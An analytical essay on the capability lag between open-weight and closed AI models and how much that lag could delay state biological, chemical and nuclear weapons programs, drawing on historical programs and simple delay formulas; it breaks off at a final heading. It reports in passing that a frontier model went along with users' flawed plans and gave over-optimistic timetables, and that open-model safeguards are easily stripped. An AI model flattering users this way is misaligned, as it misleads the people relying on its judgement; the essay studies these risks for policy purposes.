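Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched in July 2026, was close to or ahead of the best closed models on some tests and far behind them on others. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), it ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in the general text ranking run by the evaluator Arena. In Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the visible part of a website), it beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so it had no lag on that task. But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the newest closed models. On a simulated network attack, it reached step 17 on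 average, while the leading American models averaged 28.5, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

A developer can also shorten the lag in one subject by training for it. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the model then beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one public test of that skill. It was still six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's broader cyber index. A government interested in one branch of biology could likewise make its own lag shorter than the published one by training an open-weight model further in that branch, if it has suitable data and people.

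All these figures also describe past lags, because nobody can measure the lag for a level of capability until an open model reaches it. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen, and AISI cautions that its four-to-seven-month result does not predict whether open models will repeat them. If Epoch AI's six to seven months count back from GLM-5.3's launch in August, that model matched closed models from January or February, before the jumps, and the level reached in April had gone unmatched for about four months.

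### What makes the lag look shorter or longer

Epoch AI says its estimate may be too low, partly because companies don't always release their best closed models. The lag behind the best model in existence is therefore longer than the lag behind the best one on sale. For models that are released, the lag also depends on the starting date used. Epoch AI's table gives 20 December 2024 as the publication date of OpenAI's o3 and 16 April 2025 as the release date of the version it scored. For any open model first matched by o3, the choice between those dates changes the lag by almost four months.

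Epoch AI's other reason is that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder at raising public scores. CAISI used one of each for software engineering. On the public test, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0%, a gap of about six points. On a private test that CAISI wrote itself, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%, a gap of about 36 points. The two tests cover different kinds of work, so tuning for public tests may not explain all of the increase. But Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability lay between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, while CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on the private test.

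Other choices make open models look worse than they are. AISI did not try to get the most out of the open models it tested and thinks it slightly underestimated them. New open models can also take a while to get a score, and Epoch AI's May table lists DeepSeek V4 Pro without one, a month after its release. Testers also usually give each model the same number of attempts, which ignores differences in price. At advertised prices, one run of AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so someone with a fixed budget could run the open model some 70 times as often. The extra attempts could make up for some lack of ability on tasks where a success is easy to recognise, but they would help much less where someone has to check each attempt in a laboratory.

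Many people cannot run the best open-weight models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill the memory of about twenty Nvidia H200 data-centre chips. Someone with a gaming computer has to wait until a much smaller model is equally good. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that this takes a year or less.

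Some discussions of the general lag seem to use that figure. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) gives the lag as six months to a year and cites work by Somala and Emberson of Epoch AI, who wrote the August 2025 analysis of models that fit on consumer hardware. The shorter figures are the relevant ones for a state, which can afford data-centre chips.

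Most comparisons also assume access to a closed model that ordinary customers cannot get. CAISI tested the capabilities of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview with their safeguards switched off, to measure the most they could do. The versions on sale have those safeguards on. For a request that the closed model refuses, the most useful model available to a weapons scientist may already be an open one, even if it is months behind on every index. The published lag is how much longer such a scientist waits for a given capability than someone with unrestricted use of the best closed model, which few state programs are likely to have.

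### Biology and chemistry

None of the estimates in the table is for biology or chemistry alone, and AISI warns against generalizing from its cyber results to other capabilities. The nearest thing to an estimate for biology comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that evaluated GLM-5.2. It found the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Those few months could be the full lag, or GLM-5.2 may have performed like closed models released a few months before those two. In the second case, the full lag would be about two months longer, because both closed models were about two months old when GLM-5.2 came out.

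SaferAI also found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks with possible military uses or the offensive cyber tasks, whereas Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not complete the cyber test on it.

Steph Guerra's team at RAND ran biosecurity tests on a few open-weight models and found their safeguards trivial and cheap to remove. Guerra gives no scores, so her finding of comparable capability supports SaferAI's finding but doesn't make it more precise.

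Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks*, trained a version of it to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, to see what an adversary with the weights might achieve. This is a better guide to a state's use of an open model than a test of the model as released. The retrained model still performed worse than o3, a closed model that had come out 111 days before gpt-oss and was below the level at which OpenAI requires extra precautions for biology. On these tests, gpt-oss was more than three and a half months behind OpenAI's closed models.

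But the difference could be very small. Zhang reports that gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, and the best open and closed models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Wallace and colleagues thought releasing gpt-oss might add a little to what open models could already do in biology.

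The only tests that cover chemistry are general science tests. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 two public ones that mix physics, chemistry and biology, and it doesn't report scores by subject. On a set of science olympiad problems, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5%, GPT-5.5 scored 79.0% and Mythos Preview scored 83.0%. The gap between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 is about as large as the statistical error in comparing them. On graduate-level multiple-choice questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, slightly above Opus 4.8 and four points below GPT-5.5. CAISI also gave the models sensitive biology questions, and GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the American models did. CAISI scored whether the models answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were right, so this result shows only that GLM-5.2 was more willing to answer.

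Close scores on tests like these can hide a large difference. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks in biology benchmarks no longer distinguish between models and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult ones. For example, a test might have 100 questions, 80 of which every current model gets right. If a closed model also gets 16 of the remaining 20 right and an open one gets eight, they score 96 and 88 and look similar. A weapons laboratory whose own specialists can answer the 80 easy questions needs help only with the other 20, and the closed model answers twice as many of those.

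Even the hard questions don't closely resemble laboratory work. Each of CAISI's olympiad problems has a short correct answer that a grader can check. Scientists in a state program may want to know why an experiment failed, when nobody has the answer and the evidence is in results they have not shared. Guerra calls getting information out of a model "one small step" on a long pathway, and says it is really hard to test the risk across the whole pathway. An open model may answer test questions as well as a closed model from four months earlier, but the two could still differ in how well they support a project over several months, or both could be useless for it.

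Zhang objects that developers often don't specify in their evaluations who is supposed to be using the model. He proposes describing that user by six attributes: technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A state's laboratory would rank high on most of them. To test a model for such a user, evaluators would give it to experienced scientists with good equipment and see whether they solved problems they had failed to solve without it. If evaluators did this with both an open and a closed model, they could estimate the lag in uplift, which is the lag that matters to a weapons program.

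As Zhang reports, Anthropic said in February 2026 that even after extensive testing it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. By June an open-weight model had matched Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks, but the published tests do not show whether it had also done so in biology.

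## Where state weapons programs spent their years

A weapons program can last forty years without spending most of that time on work an AI model could speed up. Some of the time goes to building plants, some to waiting for money or a change of leader, and some to improving weapons the army already has. Inspectors, official commissions and historians have worked out roughly where the years went in a few programs.

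### Three biological programs

The Soviet program was the largest and longest. It began in the late 1920s and officially ended in 1992, when President Yeltsin banned the work, although the US government believes Russia still has an offensive program. The army had biological weapons by 1973, when the leadership began a huge expansion and set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and plants with a civilian cover. One reason for the expansion was that Soviet biology had fallen behind. Until the mid-1960s, the state had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected modern genetics, and some of his opponents had lost their laboratories or lives. The leadership wanted Biopreparat to catch up in molecular biology.

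The Soviet program built factories that could supply a major war, but it is hard to say how good its weapons were. According to Buchanan and colleagues, participants in the Livermore workshop thought the American and Soviet programs had mainly targeted crops and livestock. They thought such weapons could matter strategically if they worked, but that outsiders know little about how they would perform in a real attack. The Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, notes in a book review that very little was known about the Soviet program between 1972 and 1989, when the first Soviet biological weapons scientist defected.

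Iraq moved much faster. A small effort in the 1970s had produced little and closed after a few years. The government tried again in 1985, and by the start of the Gulf War in January 1991, less than six years later, it had built a large production plant in the desert and filled bombs and missile warheads. UN inspectors got Iraq to admit to the offensive program only in 1995, long after it had destroyed the weapons. The program's weak point was delivery, because Iraq had adapted bombs and warheads designed for other purposes, and they would probably have spread their contents badly.

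Project Coast, South Africa's chemical and biological program, began in 1981 under Wouter Basson, an army doctor, and worked largely through front companies. The government wound it down between 1993 and 1995. Apart from riot-control agents, it never gave the army a chemical or biological weapon for the battlefield, though it supplied poisons for killing individual opponents of apartheid. The country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission held hearings on the project in 1998. It described the science as poor for the money spent and said that Basson largely controlled the program because his superiors did not understand it well enough to oversee him.

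### Nuclear projects, fast and slow

The political scientist Jacques Hymans gives the most useful set of dates for nuclear weapons programs in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*. He lists 17 projects in which a government clearly decided to build the bomb, leaving out those that only explored the option. He counts from that decision to the first successful test or, in the rare cases without a test, to the first operational weapon. For failed projects, he counts to the year the government gave up.

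The United States took three years, from 1942 to 1945, to build its first atomic bombs. It pursued both main routes to bomb material, enriched uranium and plutonium, and finished them at almost the same time. Most of the money went into the plants that made the material rather than into designing the bomb.

China took nine years to build a bomb, from 1955 to 1964, although it was poor, diplomatically isolated, and without Soviet help after 1960. In a 2013 essay, *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, Hymans notes that the Chinese finished three years ahead of their target. He credits the project's leader, General Nie Rongzhen, who put professional skill before political reliability and protected his scientists from Mao's campaigns. Hymans argues that if Nie had been merely competent, the project would have run into the Cultural Revolution, which began in 1966, and China would probably still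 not have had a bomb a decade later.

Iraq's nuclear project started in 1982, after an Israeli air strike on an Iraqi reactor, and ended with the Gulf War in 1991. By then, Iraq had spent about a billion dollars without making any highly enriched uranium. Hymans blames leaders who distrusted and divided their scientists, as well as unreliable foreign suppliers. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq also tried to make a single bomb within months from highly enriched uranium that France and Russia had supplied years before. That effort made almost no progress either, so a lack of material was not the only obstacle.

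South Africa took five years to build a nuclear weapon, from 1974 to 1979. North Korea took 29, from 1980 to 2009, if its 2006 test is counted as a failure, as Hymans does. An agreement with the United States froze its plutonium production for eight of those years. Libya gave up after 33 years.

| Program | Start | First weapon or end | Main bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological | Late 1920s | Weapons before 1973; officially ended 1992 | Outdated biology, secrecy |
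| Iraqi biological | 1985, after a failed start in the 1970s | Filled weapons by January 1991 | Delivery |
| Project Coast | 1981 | No battlefield weapon; wound down 1993–95 | Management and oversight |
| US nuclear | 1942 | First weapon 1945 | Producing bomb material |
| Chinese nuclear | 1955 | First weapon 1964 | Industry and expertise |
| South African nuclear | 1974 | First weapon 1979 | Enriching uranium |
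| Iraqi nuclear | 1982 | No weapon; ended 1991 | Enriching uranium, bad management |
| North Korean nuclear | 1980 | First successful test 2009 | Disputed: management or the plutonium freeze |

### Two explanations of slowness

In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that developing biological weapons is difficult, slow and expensive, and that it rarely achieves what its sponsors expected, however much they spend. She interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists and examined the Iraqi and South African programs and Aum Shinrikyo.

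Her explanation starts from tacit knowledge, which matters a lot in biology because living material varies. Colleagues pass it on by working together, so whether one team's experience reaches the next depends on how a program arranges its laboratories, how long its staff stay and what it rewards them for. *Book review*, a summary of her argument, says that organisations usually fail to keep or share this knowledge, so their scientists cannot solve problems that their own field has already solved.

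Secrecy makes these problems worse. In an earlier article, also called *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ouagrham-Gormley argues that hiding a program restricts the spread of knowledge inside it. Forbidding two laboratories to talk to each other reduces the risk of a leak, but one may spend a year repeating the other's mistakes.

Scholars who discussed the book in a roundtable for ISSF, an online forum on international security, praised its evidence, especially the interviews. The interviews make it credible that poor sharing of knowledge slowed these programs, but they do not separate the years lost to this from the years spent on construction, testing or politics. An estimate of how much time AI could save would need that breakdown.

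Hymans also explains the pace of nuclear weapons projects by how they were organised, but he focuses on their leadership. All seven projects that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded when he wrote, and those took about 17 years on average. If technology set the pace, later projects should have been faster, since much of the science had become public and most later governments already had experience with research reactors.

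He attributes the slowdown to management. The early projects gave scientists and engineers control over their own work, even in Stalin's Soviet Union. Many later ones took place in states where a ruler could override officials at will and scientists advanced by pleasing him. The more such a ruler wants the bomb, the more he interferes, so strong political support can slow a project. More money does not solve the problem, since the states that failed were on average considerably richer per person when they started than those that succeeded.

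The fall in the success rate is probably not due to chance alone. If a project's date had no bearing on its success, there would be about a 0.6% chance that all seven early projects were among the ten successes, counting Iran's unresolved project as unsuccessful. The rise in the average duration is much weaker evidence, because it rests on three countries that took five, 18 and 29 years. Without North Korea, the later average falls from 17 years to less than 12.

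Another possible explanation is that the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, made later projects harder. Hymans replies that inspections and export controls were feeble until the early 1990s, and that inspectors knew nothing of Iraq's large project until after the 1991 Gulf War. But Ouagrham-Gormley's work suggests that even a weak treaty could slow a program, because a government that fears discovery divides its scientists into groups that are forbidden to talk to each other, which slows their work even if nobody is looking.

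Comparing programs within one country shows that national management doesn't fully explain how long they took. Iraq ran its biological and nuclear programs at the same time under the same ruler. The biological program had filled weapons in less than six years, while the nuclear program had no highly enriched uranium after nine. South Africa built a nuclear weapon in five years, yet Project Coast ran for more than a decade without producing a battlefield weapon. Hymans's theory leaves some room for this, because a good manager can protect one project from the state's usual practices, as Nie did. The materials also matter. Enriching uranium was a much larger industrial task for Iraq than anything its biological program required, so the same bad management had more opportunities to set the nuclear program back.

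### Do weapons programs take decades?

Some state weapons programs do take decades to produce a weapon, but "decades" often describes how long a program existed. The Soviet biological program lasted more than sixty years and had weapons for much of that time. The American nuclear program is over eighty years old, but it took three years to build a bomb.

The ten successful nuclear projects on Hymans's list took 3, 4, 5, 6, 6, 9, 10, 15, 18 and 29 years. The median is seven and a half years, and only North Korea took more than two decades. Iraq's biological program also fits this pattern. Chemical weapons can take even less time. Iraq was using them against Iran by 1983, about two years after it set up a large program.

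These durations leave out the projects that failed, so they are too short as a forecast for a government just starting a program. Six of the 17 nuclear projects ended without a weapon, and Iran's had lasted about a quarter of a century when Hymans wrote. But a government worried about a rival's program is usually worried that it will succeed, and for a successful program, five to ten years is a better first guess than several decades. Four months is about 7% of five years, a small but not negligible share, which gives less support to the view that a state program can wait out any lag.

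The measured length of a program also depends on the start date. The Carnegie Endowment's review of Hymans's book (2013) puts China's nuclear project at about half a decade, while Hymans counts nine years from the 1955 decision. Scientists often do years of relevant civilian research before a government decides to build a weapon, and serious work may begin years after the decision. Hymans warns that all lists of this kind are unreliable because governments still hide much of what they did.

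Time to a first weapon may be the wrong measure for some of the states that now worry Western governments. Participants in the Livermore workshop thought that Russia and North Korea probably have significant stockpiles of biological weapons, that Iran probably has none, and that China's position is unclear. If so, Russia and North Korea would use AI to develop new variants, which they could produce with existing plants and trained staff and perhaps deliver by existing means. Research would then be a larger part of the remaining work, so AI help with research would save a larger share of the time.

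### Which bottlenecks AI could ease

AI helps least where a program is waiting for something physical. It may help engineers diagnose a fault in an enrichment plant or reduce the number of failed designs that reach a test site, but the plant still has to run and the army still has to test the weapon.

Bad management would also be hard to fix with a model. A ruler who ignores his own physicists can ignore a model's advice too, or demand that it confirm what he already believes. AI could help indirectly if it let twenty scientists do the work of a hundred, because the program would then have fewer people to coordinate, watch and keep apart. Some of the delays that Ouagrham-Gormley describes come from dividing work among many groups, and a small team could avoid them. This would help research more than production, because a factory would still need operators.

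A program could also train an open-weight model on its own laboratory records, which might help new employees learn from colleagues who had left or whom they were not allowed to meet. But the model would hold a large part of the program's secrets in one file, and a security service that keeps laboratories apart to limit leaks may not allow that. The model would also lack much of what the staff know, because it was never in the records.

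Scarce expertise is the bottleneck AI seems best suited to ease, and the one researchers disagree about most. Brent and McKelvey challenge the idea that tacit knowledge is a barrier. They cite a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive as evidence that a motivated person can learn demanding technical work without a mentor. They also questioned three AI models from 2024 about a demanding virology task and judged the guidance accurate. They conclude that models could already guide motivated people towards a biological weapon.

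One of those three models was Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta published in July 2024. If Brent and McKelvey are right, the guidance that matters to a novice has been freely available since then, and today's lag does not restrict access to it. The lag could still delay help with the harder problems that a state's specialists are likely to have.

Their evidence shows what models can describe, but doesn't show whether a reader could then do it in a laboratory. One amateur's success with an explosive is also weak evidence about biology, where the material is alive and a mistake may not show for days. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) objects more generally that information is only one part of the chain leading to harm, and that researchers had no good model of how better information changes the risk along the rest of the chain. Participants at Livermore likewise thought new technology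 could help but could not replace the many different skills a biological weapon requires.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) take a view closer to Brent and McKelvey's. They and their co-authors at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, have about sixty years of laboratory experience between them. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, they argue that the simplest path to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak protection. Both sides could be right about different weapons, since basic skills may be enough for a crude attack but not for the reliable weapon an army wants.

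### What happened when novices used AI in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helps novices with laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had access to an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks that together imitate producing a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The other 76 had the internet but no AI.

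The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily produce. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, and they usually got further through the steps of a task even when they did not finish it. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have had no effect or even lowered the success rate, but it probably did not triple it.

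So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Results from the separate tasks are mixed on how much tacit knowledge matters. Of the participants without AI, 55% managed to grow cells, as did 69% of those with it, even though this task is supposed to depend on tacit knowledge because a beginner has to learn sterile technique and judge by eye whether the cells are healthy. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that some skills are hard to convey in text but easy enough to show on video. Assembling DNA was much harder for the participants. It depends more on choosing the right materials and sequences, which the models often got wrong.

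*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and their colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, 2026) supports this reading. It analyzed the messages between participants and models and found that the models had often given incorrect advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only thing holding participants back. It also found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. Some of what looked like a tacit-knowledge barrier in 2025 may therefore have been bad advice, and that part of the barrier will shrink as models improve.

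We can infer little from this about scientists in a state program, who already know how to grow cells, have colleagues to ask and years rather than weeks, and run into difficulties after the point at which most of the novices got stuck. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it did not require anyone to carry out the whole process as one project. Its result cannot serve as an upper limit on what experts might gain. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts may get more from a model than novices do. Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and international security at King's College London, told The Guardian, in remarks relayed by Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, that when capable organisations use AI to make pathogens more dangerous, it amplifies their expertise rather than removing the need for it.

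### Experts with a stronger model

The best public evidence on experts comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for its models Claude Mythos 5, available only to selected partners, and Fable 5, the same model with additional safeguards for general release. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It also concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, though it called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models.

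The two conclusions are compatible because the threshold is high. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists, from designing a new weapon through to using it. Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 could not replace most such people, but that it could probably speed up an expert team and materially improve its chances. A state program that already employs good specialists could therefore gain a lot from a model below the threshold.

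A defensive exercise came closest to showing that the model had crossed the threshold. Six biologists with doctorates, each working with someone skilled in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the six teams included a specialist in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist produced better plans than every team with one. Independent experts estimated that such plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, or 72.5 on average.

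If that estimate is right, the model saved more than three months on one piece of work, which is about as long as the lag. But no group worked without AI for comparison, so the estimated saving depends entirely on the experts' guess. Six teams is also a very small sample, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory or a field.

Other tests found clear weaknesses. Teams that planned a catastrophic biological attack as an exercise said the model helped least with acquiring materials and with production, and reviewers found a critical gap in every plan. In chemistry, reviewers found that scale-up problems remained and that the model's advice on them was too general for anyone but a trained chemist to carry out. A state has trained chemists, so this would hinder it less than it would a terrorist group, but its chemists would still have to do the slow work of scaling up themselves.

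Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 tended to go along with a user's assumptions, sometimes carrying out a plan after noticing a flaw in it, and that it gave over-optimistic timetables. Hymans found the same faults in badly run nuclear projects, where scientists learned to please the ruler. Strong scientists could catch the model's errors, but in a program where nobody dares to contradict the leadership, a model that tends to agree with its users could make bad decisions look better supported than they are.

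The threshold rests on the view that rare expert talent is "the limiting factor in developing novel weapons", as Anthropic puts it in its later assessment of Mythos 5.1, which it also judged to fall short. That may be true of novel weapons, which few people know how to design, but it fits the older programs less well. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people, and Iraq's nuclear scientists were enthusiastic at the start, yet both countries had serious trouble turning expertise into results. A program like theirs might gain a brilliant adviser and still be delayed by its plants, secrecy or leaders.

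No public study measures how much an AI model helps a state weapons program. Hong and colleagues studied novices. Anthropic studied small teams of experts who worked for hours or days without laboratories, and its own staff assessed the model. Governments may know more. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that key evidence about malicious actors and their technical bottlenecks remains confidential, and that testing is often too dangerous to do. An intelligence service that knows what is holding up a particular program could estimate much better how much time a model would save it, but outsiders could not check that estimate.

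## How much a late tool can delay a program

We can calculate the longest delay that a late AI model could cause a state weapons program without knowing how much the model would help. The upper bound and delay formula below are simple derivations, not findings from the literature, and they are only as reliable as their assumptions.

### The lag as an upper bound

Imagine two identical states with identical weapons programs. The first can use every AI model from the day the closed version comes out. The second relies on open weights and gets an equally capable model L months later, where L is the lag. On any given day, the second state can do whatever the first did L months earlier, because every model the first was using then has since come out with open weights. If the first state finishes in month T, the second can finish by month T + L, so

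delay ≤ L.

The second state can always copy the first state's schedule, but it can usually do better by doing other work while it waits for the tool.

The second state's delay is at most L months, whether the model makes its program twice as fast or fifty times as fast. Delays from successive models also do not accumulate. A program that uses a dozen generations of models over ten years, each arriving four months late, could still finish only four months late rather than four years, because a single four-month shift in its schedule covers all of them.

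This reasoning assumes that the lag is never longer than L for any model the program uses. This means the lag for the program's own work, which may differ from the lag on a general index. The reasoning also assumes that, L months later, the state still has the money, staff, suppliers and political support it would have had, and that foreign intelligence services have not become better at finding the program.

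### When the delay is shorter than the lag

Suppose that a closed model comes out when a stage of the program has W months of work left, and that the model makes this work go k times as fast. A state with immediate access finishes the stage in W/k months. A state that has to wait does L months of work at the old speed and the remaining W − L months' worth at the new one, which takes L + (W − L)/k months altogether. The difference is

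delay = L + (W − L)/k − W/k = L(1 − 1/k).

If a state gets a model L months late, and the model would make a stage of its program k times faster, the state loses L − L/k months. It still does L months of ordinary work while it waits, and that work would have taken L/k months with the model. The delay doesn't depend on the length of the stage, as long as the stage lasts longer than the lag.

Suppose a ten-year program has 24 months of work left that AI can speed up when the closed model appears, and the rest of the program cannot continue until that work is finished. If AI doubles the speed of the work (k = 2), immediate access cuts the 24 months to 12. With a four-month lag, the state works for four months at the old speed and then needs another ten, so it finishes two months later than it would have with immediate access. With a twelve-month lag, roughly what Epoch AI estimated in 2024,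 according to Time, it works for twelve months at the old speed and then needs another six, so it finishes six months later.

| Speed-up (k) | Program length with immediate access | Delay from a 4-month lag | Delay from a 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 114.5 months | 0.9 months | 2.8 months |
| 2 | 108 months | 2 months | 6 months |
| 10 | 98.4 months | 3.6 months | 10.8 months |
| Unlimited | 96 months | 4 months | 12 months |

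The delay depends on timing as much as on the speed-up. If the stage begins after the open model arrives, there is no delay, because the state has the model from the start of the stage. If the stage begins three months into a four-month lag, only the last month of the lag can add to the delay. But if the stage cannot start without the model, and everything else has to wait for that stage, the program is delayed by the whole lag.

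A state may finish a short task before the open model arrives. It then loses the time the model would have saved, W(1 − 1/k), where W is the time the task takes without the model and k is the factor by which the model speeds it up. The experts' guess in Anthropic's crop-protection exercise implies a k of about 36, so the time lost would be nearly as long as such a plan takes by ordinary means.

Models also keep improving while a stage is under way. Suppose that three successive models each arrive four months late and each double the speed of the work, making it eight times as fast as at the start. The total delay is 4 × (1 − 1/8), or three and a half months. The state can later make up the work lost during the early waits at eight times the original speed, so this takes little time.

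A delay to one stage may not delay the program at all. *On the Complexity of Delaying an Adversary's Project* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2005) models a weapons program as a network of tasks, some of which have to wait for others. The earliest possible finish depends on the longest chain of tasks that must follow one another. Any stage outside that chain has some slack, and it delays the program only if it runs late by more than that slack. If research could run three months late without holding anything else up, a two-month delay to the research would not delay the program, and a six-month delay would delay it by three months.

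In their model, an outside power with a limited budget delays some of the tasks, for example with military strikes or embargoes. The program's manager sees what has been delayed and responds by paying to speed up other tasks or by switching to a different technology. A state waiting for an AI model could respond similarly. It could spend money on more scientists to recover some of the lost time. It might also be able to predict roughly when the open model will arrive, and do its construction first and its research later.

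A follow-up paper, *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2009), applied the method to a published case with three alternative technologies for enriching uranium. One task required by all three was a weak point for the state no matter how much effort the outside power could spend. Withholding a model would be similarly effective only if every practical route to the weapon depended on it. A program does not depend on the model in this way if its specialists can do the same work without it, only more slowly.

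### What is known about the speed-up

The value of k for weapons work is unknown, but there are estimates for civilian research. In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) reviewed 16 publications that reported how much AI or automation had sped up a task. Most of the speed-up factors were either below 3 or far higher, and the very high ones came from specific tasks in favourable conditions. Hebenstreit and colleagues settled on a factor of 2 as a realistic estimate for current AI, for both laboratory and desk work.

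The speed-up for a whole project is smaller than for its parts, because some of the time is fixed. Hebenstreit and colleagues calculate it as

total time = compressible time ÷ speed-up + fixed time.

In their example, a 36-month project consists of 24 months of desk work and 12 months in the laboratory, three of which depend on biological processes that cannot be sped up. If AI doubles the speed of everything else, the project takes 19.5 months, an overall speed-up of about 1.8. If AI doubles the speed of only the desk work, the project takes 24 months, an overall speed-up of 1.5. In that case, a four-month lag would delay the project by about six weeks.

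That last figure is based on the AI-assisted work being spread evenly through the project. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in hardware design, gives an example in which AI makes a fifth of the work 20 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. The whole job then goes only 1.235 times as fast, and even an infinitely fast AI would raise that only to 1.25. With the same proportions, a four-month lag in getting the AI would delay a 24-month stage of a weapons program by about three weeks if the AI-assisted work is spread evenly. The delay would be 3.8 months if all of that work comes at the beginning, and zero if it all comes at the end. Predicting the delay therefore requires knowing what the program is doing when the model appears, as well as the average speed-up.

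Civilian researchers also face delays that a secret program can skip. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite average waits of 50 to 138 days for ethics approval and 199 days between a preprint and its publication. A weapons laboratory avoids both, but secrecy, military testing and plant construction add delays of their own. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* lists expertise, laboratory access, materials, equipment, procurement controls and detection among the hard constraints on misuse. A better model may do little to shorten the time these take.

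The table's unlimited speed-up row probably describes few real programs. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, predicts that AI will give specialists mainly speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting rather than entirely new basic abilities. Specialists who can already do the work, even slowly, do not have to wait for the tool. A program to build a novel weapon that nobody on its staff knows how to design could be an exception.

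Tests of whether AI helps people succeed do not provide an estimate of k either, because researchers would have to measure how much sooner AI lets a team finish work it can eventually do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes one such test, a recent study in which AI without safeguards helped substantially with tasks that stand in for acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier studies had found little or no effect.

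### If the lag widens

A program that begins when open models are four months behind closed ones may still be running when they are a year behind. The think tank CNAS (2024) discussed how rising costs and greater secrecy might lengthen the lag. The lag has since shortened on several measures, but those pressures could still lengthen it.

Open models may also take longer to reach today's frontier than the current lag suggests. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading and a following country in AI. It distinguishes the follower's lag from its catch-up time, which is how long it would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped. In the main scenario, the follower is six months behind but needs twelve months to catch up, because much of its progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and there are fewer of these to pick up as the gap closes.

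Gan took both the six and the twelve months as inputs from a published scenario, so they are not evidence about real countries. The model matches them only if the follower gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader. But the mechanism could also apply to open-weight developers if they depend heavily on closed developers' discoveries. A pause or greater secrecy at the frontier could then make a state wait longer than the measured lag for a model as good as today's best.

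The upper bound still holds if L is the longest wait for any model the program uses. If the lag grows from four months to twelve, the program finishes at most twelve months late. If the state can do the work without the model, it also never loses more than the time the model would have saved. In the ten-year example, that is twelve months, even if no open model of that quality ever appears. The delay could be endless only if the work is impossible without the model.

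### If the program misses a deadline

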